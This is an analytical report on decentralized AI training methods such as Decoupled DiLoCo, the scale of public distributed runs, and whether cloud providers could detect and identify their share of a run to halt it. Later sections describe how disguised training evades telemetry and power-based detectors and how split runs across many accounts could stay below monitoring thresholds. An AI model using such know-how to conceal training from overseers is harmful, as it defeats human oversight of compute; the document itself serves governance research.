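Douillard, Rush and colleagues wrote a simulator that sets when chips fail and how long they stay offline. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, which means a failure every 26 seconds in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. They call this rate aggressive, and it is more than three times the per-chip rate that Salpekar and colleagues expected at Meta.

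When a chip fails in the simulation, its whole group of chips, called a slice, drops out and returns after a random delay. The node containing that slice pauses for tens of seconds to reorganize, then continues with its remaining slices. The simulator records these events in a list that the researchers call a tape. They then trained real models on roughly a thousand chips and had the software follow the tape, so that nodes paused, shrank their batches and rejoined at the recorded times. The goodput figures (the share of allotted machine time spent on useful training steps) come from the simulator, while the test scores come from the trained models.

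The main comparison was with elastic data parallelism, a method that Google described in its report on Gemini 2.5. It also continues with fewer slices after a failure, but all the chips have to pause while the system reorganizes. The table shows the simulated goodput:

| | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
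| Data parallelism, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 nodes | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 nodes | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 nodes | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 nodes | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

With 1.2 million chips, eight nodes reach 88 percent, compared with 58 percent for elastic data parallelism. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports a larger gap, 88 percent versus 27 percent, because its baseline can't continue with fewer slices.

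The 88 percent figure also appears in the table for an elastic run on 150,000 chips, which is the size of each node when eight nodes share 1.2 million chips. Each node loses as much time to its own failures as a separate run of that size would, but decoupling keeps it from also losing time to failures in the other seven. At least one of the eight nodes was training practically all the time.

The failures hardly affected the quality of the model. The team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with each method, with failures following the tape for 1.2 million chips. Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on seven text tests and 58.6 on seven image tests, while elastic data parallelism averaged 69.7 and 59.4. The results were similar for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 2.8 billion.

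The team then gave the 5-billion-parameter models some of the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. On the math problems in GSM8K, the model from ordinary training scored 23.8 percent, while the Decoupled DiLoCo models scored 35.4 percent when trained without failures and 28.7 percent when trained with them. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge, ordinary training did better, scoring 21.4 percent against 18.6 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo without failures and 18.3 percent with them. It's hard to see why a different way of synchronizing would raise math scores and lower knowledge scores, so much of the difference is probably chance.

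The largest dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) in the team's quality comparison had 9 billion parameters. Without failures, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 68.0 on the text tests and ordinary training scored 67.8. On the image tests, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 55.3 against 56.2, and it trailed by about two points for a 5-billion-parameter model in the same series. The paper describes the two methods as equal at every size. That seems fair for text, but the image scores are consistent with a small loss.

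### Borrowing chips for part of the day

Since nodes can join and leave freely, an operator could use chips that are idle only at night. To test this, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens with four permanent nodes and added between one and twelve more from time to time. The total amount of computation stayed the same, and the extra nodes were available for half of it. The table gives the training time relative to a run with only the four permanent nodes:

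| Nodes while the extra ones are present | Decoupled DiLoCo | Data parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Data parallelism saved time only with more than twice the usual number of nodes, because training stopped whenever a new node downloaded the model, and each exchange took longer over distant connections. Decoupled DiLoCo's savings match a simple calculation that assumes nodes join and leave without slowing the run. For example, if four times as many nodes do half of the work, that half takes a quarter of its usual time, and the whole run takes 0.5 + 0.125, or about 0.62, of the usual time. Test scores stayed about the same in all cases.

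This experiment comes closer to isolation than the simulated failures do. In the last row, the run repeatedly dropped from 16 nodes to four, losing three quarters of its computing power, and the model was no worse. But the operator had planned these departures, and four nodes stayed throughout.

### Mixing fast and slow chips

A developer who rents from whichever provider has capacity will probably end up with different kinds of chips. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight nodes, four with Google's TPU v5p chips and four with another type of TPU. The slowest node was 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added artificial speed differences of another 10 percent. They compared three rules for the synchronizer:

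| Rule | Goodput | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight nodes | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one node, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one node, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the synchronizer usually merged the work of just one node at a time, and the model became much worse. A quorum of one keeps the run going, but the model's quality depends on several nodes usually contributing to each update. The grace window made that possible without slowing the run.

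In ordinary data parallelism, the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole run, which gives developers a reason to rent identical machines. Decoupled DiLoCo weakens that reason. Douillard says it could also extend the useful life of older chips and help when new ones reach some sites before others.

### Eight nodes across the United States

Most of these experiments simulated distance or ignored it, but in one test the team spread eight nodes across the United States, with three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model, larger than any dense model in the quality comparisons. According to Douillard, the sites had connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s, which data centers can often get without building new lines.

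The run was about as fast as one with all eight nodes in the same data center. Exchanges took longer, but each one finished before the next training step did, so the chips didn't have to wait. Ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning to use data parallelism between distant sites would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

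The test shows that the method works at full speed over real long-distance connections. It provides less evidence about model quality, since the paper compares the 12-billion-parameter runs only on speed, not on test scores.

The low bandwidth depends partly on compression. Rounding the values in the updates from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09 percent, even with simulated failures. With 2 bits, the loss rose by 32 percent. Sarfi and colleagues had used 2 bits successfully in SparseLoCo, but their nodes saved the rounding errors and added them to later updates.

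### Two clusters 9,000 miles apart

Google's test stayed within one country. A run between distant continents would face a longer delay, which more bandwidth can't remove.

If a developer trained a 32-billion-parameter model on two clusters 9,000 miles apart, light would take about 0.15 seconds to make the round trip between them through optical fiber. Ordinary data parallelism would add this delay to every training step.

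A full set of 32 billion weights, at 16 bits each, would take about 20 seconds to cross a 25 Gb/s link, which would be far too long after every step. If the clusters instead sent one of 24 fragments at each step, as in Google's experiments, each fragment would take less than a second, and the chips could keep training in the meantime.

Dividing the work between two clusters does not have to make the model worse either. The largest models that Charles and colleagues tested did at least as well with two replicas as with ordinary data parallelism.

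Such a run would be easy to disrupt, though. If one of two equal clusters disappears, the run loses half its computing power and the remaining cluster has nothing to synchronize with. That cluster could still continue as an ordinary run on one site if it has a full copy of the model.

### Random failures and deliberate isolation

If a provider disconnected one node of a Decoupled DiLoCo run, the synchronizer would handle it like a hardware failure, setting that node's weight in the merge to zero and continuing without a restart. With a quorum of one, the run would continue even if seven of eight nodes disappeared. In the short term, a provider acting alone could therefore slow such a run but not halt it, unless it hosts every node or the synchronizer.

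We learn less from the experiments about what happens afterward. Chips failed at random and independently, so several nodes were very unlikely to lose all their slices at once, but a provider that hosts three of the eight nodes would remove all three together. INTELLECT-1 became unstable when a third of its nodes disappeared at the same time. Google's method handles such a loss better in principle, but nobody has reported testing this on a large model.

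The simulated failures were also temporary. Douillard writes that in testing the system lost entire nodes and reintegrated them when they came back online. An isolated node does not come back, so the run permanently loses its computing power unless the operator finds a replacement. Each node trains on its own share of the text, so the rest of the isolated node's share also goes unused unless the operator assigns it to other nodes.

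The failures affected the training chips but not the synchronizer, which the researchers put on especially reliable machines. If its provider shut it down, the nodes would probably keep training for a while, because they never wait for it. But they would no longer receive shared fragments, and their copies of the model would slowly diverge, so the operator would have to replace the synchronizer soon. That wouldn't be very hard, because the synchronizer needs no scarce chips. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the shared weights and momentum take up about 96 gigabytes at four bytes per number, which fits in the memory of an ordinary server. An operator with a recent checkpoint could restart the synchronizer at another company.

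Google also fully controlled its runs. Its Pathways system assigned machines to all the nodes and to the synchronizer, so the company could have stopped an entire run with its own tools. It never had to deal with a provider that wanted to end its part of the run.

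## How large dispersed runs are and could become

Large companies that train across their own sites over dedicated fiber work at a far larger scale than contributors who pool hardware over the ordinary internet. Google simulated failures on 1.2 million chips, while at most 160 GPUs contributed to any one round of Covenant-72B. Only the pooled runs might have nobody in charge, and so far they have been small.

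### Runs over the public internet

The number of parameters is a poor guide to the size of a run, because a developer can train a huge model on very little text. Researchers instead count FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass takes four. This gives a simple estimate:

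FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The table applies it to four runs and compares them with xAI's Grok 4. As of September 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | How many times larger Grok 4 was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Covenant-72B | 73 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
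| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 |

Orion-100B has the most parameters but is by far the smallest run. Cruz reports that it ran for about two days on 48 A100s before the team stopped it to save money. All 48 GPUs were in five data centers in the United States, although he calls the hardware globally distributed.

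In December 2025, Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers on decentralized training and found that the largest runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. But their compute had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for the leading developers. If both trends held, runs over the internet would catch up in five and a half years.

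The gap has probably widened since then. Covenant-72B, which was still training when Epoch AI wrote, also used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, a model from 2025. Frontier compute is still growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, so the largest undisclosed runs are probably several times bigger than Grok 4. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and finished 13 to 16 months later. That is growth of five- to sevenfold a year, which would hardly close the gap.

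No larger run seems to have followed. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that Teutonic, Covenant's successor on Bittensor, had promised its 1-trillion-parameter model for May, but the model it finished in August had only 10 billion parameters.

In August 2026, the Marin project used a single donation of compute to begin a larger training run than any of these networks has carried out. Its model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the donation came from a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. Marin publishes its code, data and training curves during the run, but one project runs the training. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives the planned total as 2.7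 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times that of Covenant-72B, on 11 server racks with 72 GPUs each.

### Nine minutes in the largest data center

Epoch AI also estimated that the network that trained Covenant-72B had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 1/300 of the 3 × 10²⁰ it estimated for a leading data center such as Microsoft's site in Atlanta.

Epoch AI's estimate of the network's speed looks too high. Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP over about 90 days, or roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a fifteenth of Epoch AI's estimate. That estimate is close to the theoretical maximum of the 24 machines that submitted updates in an average round. Epoch AI assumed that the data center achieves 30 percent of its theoretical maximum during training, but it may not have made the same allowance for the network. With the slower speed, the gap between the network and the data center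 was about 5,000-fold.

The gap between dispersed runs and the largest data centers has grown since, because the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 30 percent of that rate, Colossus 2 would need about nine minutes to perform as many operations as the whole Covenant-72B run.

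### Could the methods handle a frontier run?

Epoch AI doesn't think internet bandwidth will limit these runs soon. It starts from INTELLECT-1, which exchanged 8-bit values every 100 steps. Sending 4-bit values, and only a quarter of them, would make each message eight times smaller, so the same connections could support a model eight times larger. A larger model needs proportionally more text, so training compute would grow with the square of model size, in this case 64-fold. Overlapping most of the communication with computation, as in Streaming DiLoCo, could then double the model's size and quadruple the compute.

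Together, these steps would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the compute used to train Grok 4, so reaching the frontier would take further improvements. Epoch AI is optimistic because many other techniques exist, though it acknowledges nobody has tested them all together at scale. Covenant-72B supports this view, since 146-fold compression worked on a model seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

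### Folding@home and Bitcoin

The size of future runs would then depend on how much hardware contributors provide. Epoch AI looked for precedents in Bitcoin and Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins.

At its peak, Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. If volunteers sustained that rate for 100 days, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is similar to the computation used to train GPT-4 and more than 40 times that used for Covenant-72B. However, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by late 2025 the largest data center could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 in a month. That data center could do Folding@home's 100 days of computation in a day and a half.

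Folding@home's speed also overstates what its computers could contribute to training. Each volunteer's machine receives its own piece of a simulation, works on it alone and sends back the result. A slow machine delays only its own piece, and a slow connection hardly matters. In training, the nodes have to keep combining their work, and each needs enough memory for a full copy of the model or at least one stage of it.

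In Pluralis's Node0 run, volunteers' GPUs performed only about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in three weeks. Snewin counted more than 1,700 of these GPUs, though not all were connected at once. INTELLECT-1 performed 37 times as much computation in six weeks with at most 112 data center GPUs. Exchanges failed more often on slower connections, so for Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues set the bandwidth a contributor needed at 200 megabits per second, more than three times a typical home upload speed.

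Bitcoin is a precedent for large spending on a decentralized computing network. Its miners run machines that repeat one calculation for a chance to earn new coins. Epoch AI used the network's total speed and the cost of new mining equipment to estimate that the hardware and its buildings are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI data center that could perform a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

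Bitcoin mining machines would be useless for training models because their chips can do only the calculation used in mining. Miners also exchange almost no data, while a gigawatt of GPUs spread across many sites would lose some speed to communication. Bitcoin therefore shows how much equipment strangers will buy when a protocol pays them, but it is little evidence of how well dispersed equipment could train a model.

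From these two precedents, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as today. It expects this to leave room for three to six more years of rapid growth. At 20-fold a year, though, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months, and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. The networks would need five and a half years to catch up, so they would reach even the higher limit well before then.

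### Chips, money and motive

Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that its developers are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. Gathering it depends on whether contributors can find idle chips and pay for them, and whether they have a reason to.

The world has enough chips for a dispersed run on the scale of Grok 4. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide in late 2025. About 100,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of that total, could match Grok 4's training compute in 100 days at 30 percent of their maximum speed. Even with the sixfold loss of efficiency that Epoch AI's naive extrapolation gives for 10,000 nodes, the run would need only about 4 percent of the total.

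It's harder to say how many chips are idle. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but other companies may have been using the rest. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world total. A network that wanted 100,000 H100s would probably have to rent many of them from these five, directly or through resellers, and the owners could take the chips back.

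Cruz puts the cost of renting a Covenant-72B node, which has eight B200s, at about $50 an hour. At that rate, 24 nodes would cost $2.6 million for 90 days, and a run with 1,000 times as much compute would cost $2.6 billion at the same efficiency. By comparison, Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the field's leading start-ups had raised about $145 million in total.

Contributors can pay for the hardware themselves, as Bitcoin miners do. But a mining chip has no other use, while the owner of a B200 GPU can rent it to an AI company, so a network has to pay contributors about the market rent for months. Bittensor pays in a token whose price can fall sharply, as it did when Covenant AI left.

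Epoch AI thinks leading companies are unlikely to train over the public internet because they can afford more efficient data centers. People who fear losing access to those companies' models might have more reason to do it. Galaxy, an investment firm, argued in 2026 that a dispute between Anthropic and the US government had given open AI projects their clearest outside boost yet, but it still placed decentralized training networks orders of magnitude behind the frontier.

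Epoch AI's conclusion seems sound for volunteers and start-ups. It is less certain for a government or a rich company that wants to hide a run and doesn't mind wasting compute. Such a developer could afford to rent or buy moderate numbers of chips in many places, without persuading strangers to join.

### Ten gigawatts at 23 sites

Large companies have reason to spread a training run across several sites because few places can supply enough electricity for it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run. Its data centers would stand next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber-optic cable would connect them.

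The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them for each token.

The design uses ordinary data parallelism. Each step takes 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for exchanging gradients, so that even if no computing happens in the meantime, the run takes only 5 percent longer. With links of 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second between neighboring sites, an exchange fits within the limit:

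Sending the gradient: 72 trillion × 16 bits / 6 petabits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

Distance: 4,800 km × 5 millionths of a second per km ≈ 0.02 seconds

Each link would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic undersea cable. Yet the whole network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers, so connecting distant sites would add little to the total. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to run, and to combine distant sites mainly for projects above 10 gigawatts.

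Nobody could easily hide such a network. The smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, and Epoch AI already tracks large data centers using satellite images and building permits. Transformer reports that only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites, so a government could monitor their chip purchases. It adds that connecting the sites by cable would require large, visible construction projects.

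The argument about cables is the weakest part of this because it assumes that the sites exchange data at every step. If they used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 4-bit values, each would send 288 trillion bits every eight minutes, or about 600 gigabits per second. A single channel on an ordinary fiber pair carries 800 gigabits per second, by Epoch AI's figures, so a company could probably lease enough capacity without building anything. But Covenant-72B, the largest model trained with such a method, is 1,000 times smaller than the one in the design. Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges, so a shift toward it could remove the need for both large sites and new cables.

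The buildings, power supply and chip orders would still be conspicuous without the cables. A developer could divide 10 gigawatts among 1,000 sites of 10 megawatts each, but Epoch AI sees little benefit in very small data centers "except perhaps for concealing them." The developer would still have to buy 3.7 million GPUs.

### Small runs that start from strong models

These differences in scale are mostly reassuring for anyone who might want to stop a run in an emergency. The training of one of the most capable AI systems would almost certainly take place on the premises of a known company or its cloud provider. The runs that might lack an owner have so far produced much weaker models.

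A small run can still involve a highly capable model if it starts from one that someone else has published. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, so its participants had a strong reasoning model without paying for its original training.

Further training of this kind can take very little compute. The chat version of Covenant-72B took about 6.5 × 10²¹ additional FLOP, little more than 1 percent of the compute used in the original run. The network that trained Covenant-72B could have done this in about 29 hours. A rule that applies only above a training-compute threshold could easily miss such a run. Anyone deciding how urgently to stop it would need to know which model it started from.

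## Whether one provider could recognize its share of a run

Suppose a cloud company hears that some of its servers may belong to a run that somebody wants to stop. It can often tell from its own machines that a customer is training a model. To know that the customer's job is part of a larger one, it also needs information about the other companies' machines involved. To know which run the job belongs to, it needs further evidence, such as an account name or an address, which usually has to come from outside the company.

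A provider that is given the right identifier, such as the customer's account number, can recognize its share of a run without analyzing things like the customer's power use.

### What a provider sees

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that cloud companies keep records for regulators and check what their largest customers do. They read providers' privacy policies and held six interviews with providers to find out what these companies already record:

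| Information | Examples | Did providers collect it? | How reliable is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Customers can give false details |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very hard for a customer to alter |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Changes only if the customer changes the work itself |
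| Machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some did | Changes only if the customer changes the work itself |
| Job | Code, data, training settings | No | |

Multiplying the number of chips by the hours of use gives an upper limit on the computation a customer can have performed. The provider gets this figure from its invoices, but it doesn't show whether the customer trained one model or ran a hundred small jobs.

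Providers design their services so that they can't normally inspect a customer's code or data, and their privacy policies limit how they may use the information they can see. Encryption also hides the content of network traffic. A provider can see how much data a machine sends, when and to which address, but not whether the data is a pseudo-gradient or a backup.

Confidential computing goes further by protecting data even while the chip is working on it, so the machine's owner can't read it. Heim and colleagues hoped that the same technology would let customers prove certain facts about a job, such as which model it runs, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, engineers still had to develop this.

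The provider's customer may also be an intermediary, such as the platform through which contributors to INTELLECT-1 could rent servers. US cloud companies are not legally required to verify their customers' identities, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

### Is the customer training a model?

The easiest way for a provider to find out whether a customer is contributing to a distributed run is to ask the customer. Heim and colleagues suggested that customers who rent large clusters should declare what they use them for, and that providers should check the answers automatically and follow up when in doubt. Contributors to a public run have little reason to lie about it, and many of INTELLECT-1's contributors are named on the model's web page.

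Providers can check such answers because training leaves physical traces. The backward pass adds computation, and training repeats the same phases for weeks, while a chatbot's workload depends on when people ask questions.

Early results were promising but came from controlled conditions. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified which of ten model designs an AI job used with 95 percent accuracy, based on data from more than 3,000 jobs on a research cluster. In most such studies, the researchers ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high for a company that has to report its customers to a regulator.

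*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a much wider range of hardware. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that every recent Nvidia chip provides, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They took these once a second during 1,404 runs, made up of 867 training runs, 352 inference runs (running a finished model) and 185 runs of other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, then classified each 30-second window as training or not.

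The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the others. If a provider checked one window from each of 10,000 servers that weren't training, it would wrongly flag about 300 of them. The provider could watch those servers for longer, but it couldn't safely disconnect customers based on one window.

The classifier needs the sequence of readings because readings from a single moment can mislead. On one type of GPU, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 settings for jobs that weren't training, and in 101 of them the ratio of calculation to memory traffic was within the range for training.

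These readings are useful only if the provider can trust them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the operating system underneath. An outside inspector who suspects the hardware's owner needs another source of readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200, the successor to the H100, and measured changes in the current ten million times a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work, even for language models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update at the end of each step, when the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and draws less power.

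A meter on the cable that supplies a whole building would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated what such a meter would show. In ordinary synchronous training, thousands of chips compute together and then wait together while they exchange gradients, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. The exact rhythm drifts as chips slow down or heat up. The detector therefore divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and looks for a rhythm that persists while changing only slowly. It gives each possible path through the frames a score:

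V = [sum of ln(Sⱼ / Mⱼ) − sum of |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|] / 36

Here Sⱼ is the strength of the power swings at the frequency chosen for frame j, and Mⱼ is the median strength over all the frequencies searched. The second sum subtracts one point for every sixteenth of a hertz the path jumps between frames. The detector reports training if the best path scores above about 0.91. In one inference-only example, the best path scored 0.73.

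| | Chip's own sensors | Probe on the power cable | Meter for a whole building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 930 five-second recordings | Simulated power use |
| Largest real setup | Eight GPUs in one server | One GPU | None |
| Result | 98.2% correct | 97% correct | At least 96% of five-minute windows with training detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Included low-communication training? | No | No | No |

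Detection became less reliable when the teams disguised the training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognized only 43 to 87 percent of the hardest cases when the kind of disguise was new to it. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute windows, but a full day of observation still exposed 87 percent of the runs disguised this way.

None of these experiments included DiLoCo or a similar method. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* does use DiLoCo as a test case, but for limits on the bandwidth between chips, not for recognizing training. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development.)

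The classifier that uses the chip's own sensors would probably still work on a DiLoCo node. Between exchanges, an INTELLECT-1 node was an ordinary eight-GPU server training a language model for 38 minutes at a time, and Rahman and Tajdari had many of those in their data. About five out of six 30-second windows would fall between exchanges.

The building meter is less likely to help. Kimpson and colleagues searched for cycles lasting between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, but INTELLECT-1's training steps took about 23 seconds and Covenant-72B's about 40. Detecting slower cycles would require longer frames. In most of their simulations, the job they were looking for also used 90 percent of the power for AI work, while a single rented server uses a tiny part of a large data center's power. They add that the meter detects a regular rhythm, which other work can also produce, and that its readings don't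 identify which run produced the rhythm.

### Is the job part of something larger?

A provider that has recognized a training job still doesn't know whether the job extends beyond its own hardware. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists this as an unsolved problem, in the context of customers who split a job among several accounts, providers or clusters.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could solve this problem together. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier model training, that these companies know who their customers are and keep the records described above, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. They acknowledge that such reporting only partly existed and that the obstacles are mainly political. They also assume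 that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more would be out of date.

In Seferis and Fist's method, the provider first sorts each customer's jobs. It compares a job's total computation, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with a threshold for each. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as potential training. The provider ignores a job that exceeds none, unless the customer has declared it as training. Seferis and Fist would accept many false alarms at this stage, since an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a dangerous run that nobody notices.

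The provider or regulator then looks at all of one customer's flagged jobs together. It adds up the computation of jobs that ran one after another, because each may have continued from the previous job's checkpoint. It also adds up the computation of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If a total exceeds the legal limit, someone inspects the customer.

This would probably work against a developer who divides a frontier run into a few very large pieces, but the public runs consist of much smaller ones. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations for a single job, and the whole Covenant-72B run took less than half of that. They would set the speed threshold low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations, that means about 10¹⁸ per second, roughly 60 times the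 theoretical maximum of a server with eight H100s. A single server also has no fast links to other machines, so a node of INTELLECT-1 would have fallen below all three thresholds.

The method also groups jobs by customer. That works for one developer who rents from ten companies, but at least 70 accounts took part in Covenant-72B, and each would have looked like a separate small customer. Someone would also have to compare data exchanges between different customers, which Seferis and Fist's algorithm doesn't do.

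They think the exchanges would stand out. Even if a method reduces communication a thousandfold, they argue, the nodes of a frontier run would still send each other a lot of data at regular intervals. They also argue that a training job normally has no reason to exchange anything with the outside world, so any job that does is suspicious. That last point seems too strong, because careful developers regularly copy their checkpoints to another site, and a checkpoint can take up several terabytes.

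Incoming data is probably the better clue. A job that only saves checkpoints sends far more than it receives, while a node in a shared run also has to download the other nodes' work. In each round, a Covenant-72B node processed about 12 million tokens, which take up less than 50 megabytes at four bytes per token, but it downloaded about 38 gigabytes. It's hard to explain a download that large as training text.

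Choosing a threshold that catches shared runs and spares other customers is much harder. Seferis and Fist suggest setting it by multiplying the size of a frontier model by its number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. For DeepSeek v3, the full gradients add up to about 630,000 terabytes, so a thousandfold reduction gives a threshold of 630 terabytes. Covenant-72B's nodes sent 4,400 times less data than they would have with full gradients at every step. If the same compression worked for DeepSeek v3, which nobody has tested, two nodes would exchange about 290 terabytes over the whole run and stay below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch them, but it would also catch more customers who have nothing to do with training.

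Seferis and Fist concede that their approach fails if nodes can train with almost no communication, and that many small jobs would be harder to detect than a few large ones. They haven't tried their algorithms on real data. When they wrote, published experiments with low-communication training had reached about 1 billion parameters, and they doubted that it would work for much larger models. Covenant-72B has weakened that argument, although it used only about a thousandth of the computation of a frontier run.

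Kryś and colleagues are more doubtful about what providers can do today. They agree that the amount of data transferred and the IP addresses at the other end might reveal a split run, but they expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. They note that INTELLECT-1's nodes synchronized only once every 38 minutes, which leaves few events to observe, and that work on customer identification and monitoring is progressing too slowly. They still recommend the proposals by Seferis and Fist to anyone looking for a solution. The two groups disagree more about how soon the necessary cooperation will exist than about whether detection is possible.

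Sharing information helps providers recognize a distributed run because each provider sees only one end of a connection. A data center that hosted one INTELLECT-1 node could have noticed about eight minutes of heavy traffic every 46 minutes. If a data center in another country had recorded traffic at exactly the same times, the two sets of records would have been strong evidence that both were working on the same job. A provider that hosts several nodes can make this comparison alone.

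### Which run is it?

Even good evidence of a shared run doesn't show which one it is. The public runs differ in what a provider could have learned from its own records and in who could have told it the rest:

| Node | Would it look like training? | Sign of a larger run | Who could identify the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Yes | Bursts of traffic about every 46 minutes | Prime Intellect, which admitted the nodes |
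| Covenant-72B | Yes | Large downloads about every 21 minutes | Anyone who could read the participants' storage details |
| Pluralis-8B, contributor | Probably, though the node held only some of the layers | Constant exchange with routing programs | Pluralis, whose Authorizer admitted the nodes |
| INTELLECT-2, contributor | No, because it only generated answers | A new 62-gigabyte model for nearly every round | Prime Intellect, which assigned the problems |

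A provider shouldn't search only for training jobs. Most of the machines in INTELLECT-2 ran inference, so a provider looking for training jobs would have missed them even with a perfect classifier.

Covenant-72B is the best starting point for a search because its participants published the read keys of their storage accounts on the blockchain. Someone looking for the nodes could have taken these keys to Cloudflare, which stored the files and could look up who had opened each account. Any GPU rental company could then have searched its customer records for the same name or payment details.

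It could also have searched its connection records for the storage accounts' addresses. This works only if the records contain full site names, because many customers of a storage service may share a numeric address. Connecting to the accounts also doesn't prove that someone took part, since anyone with the keys could download the updates without training anything.

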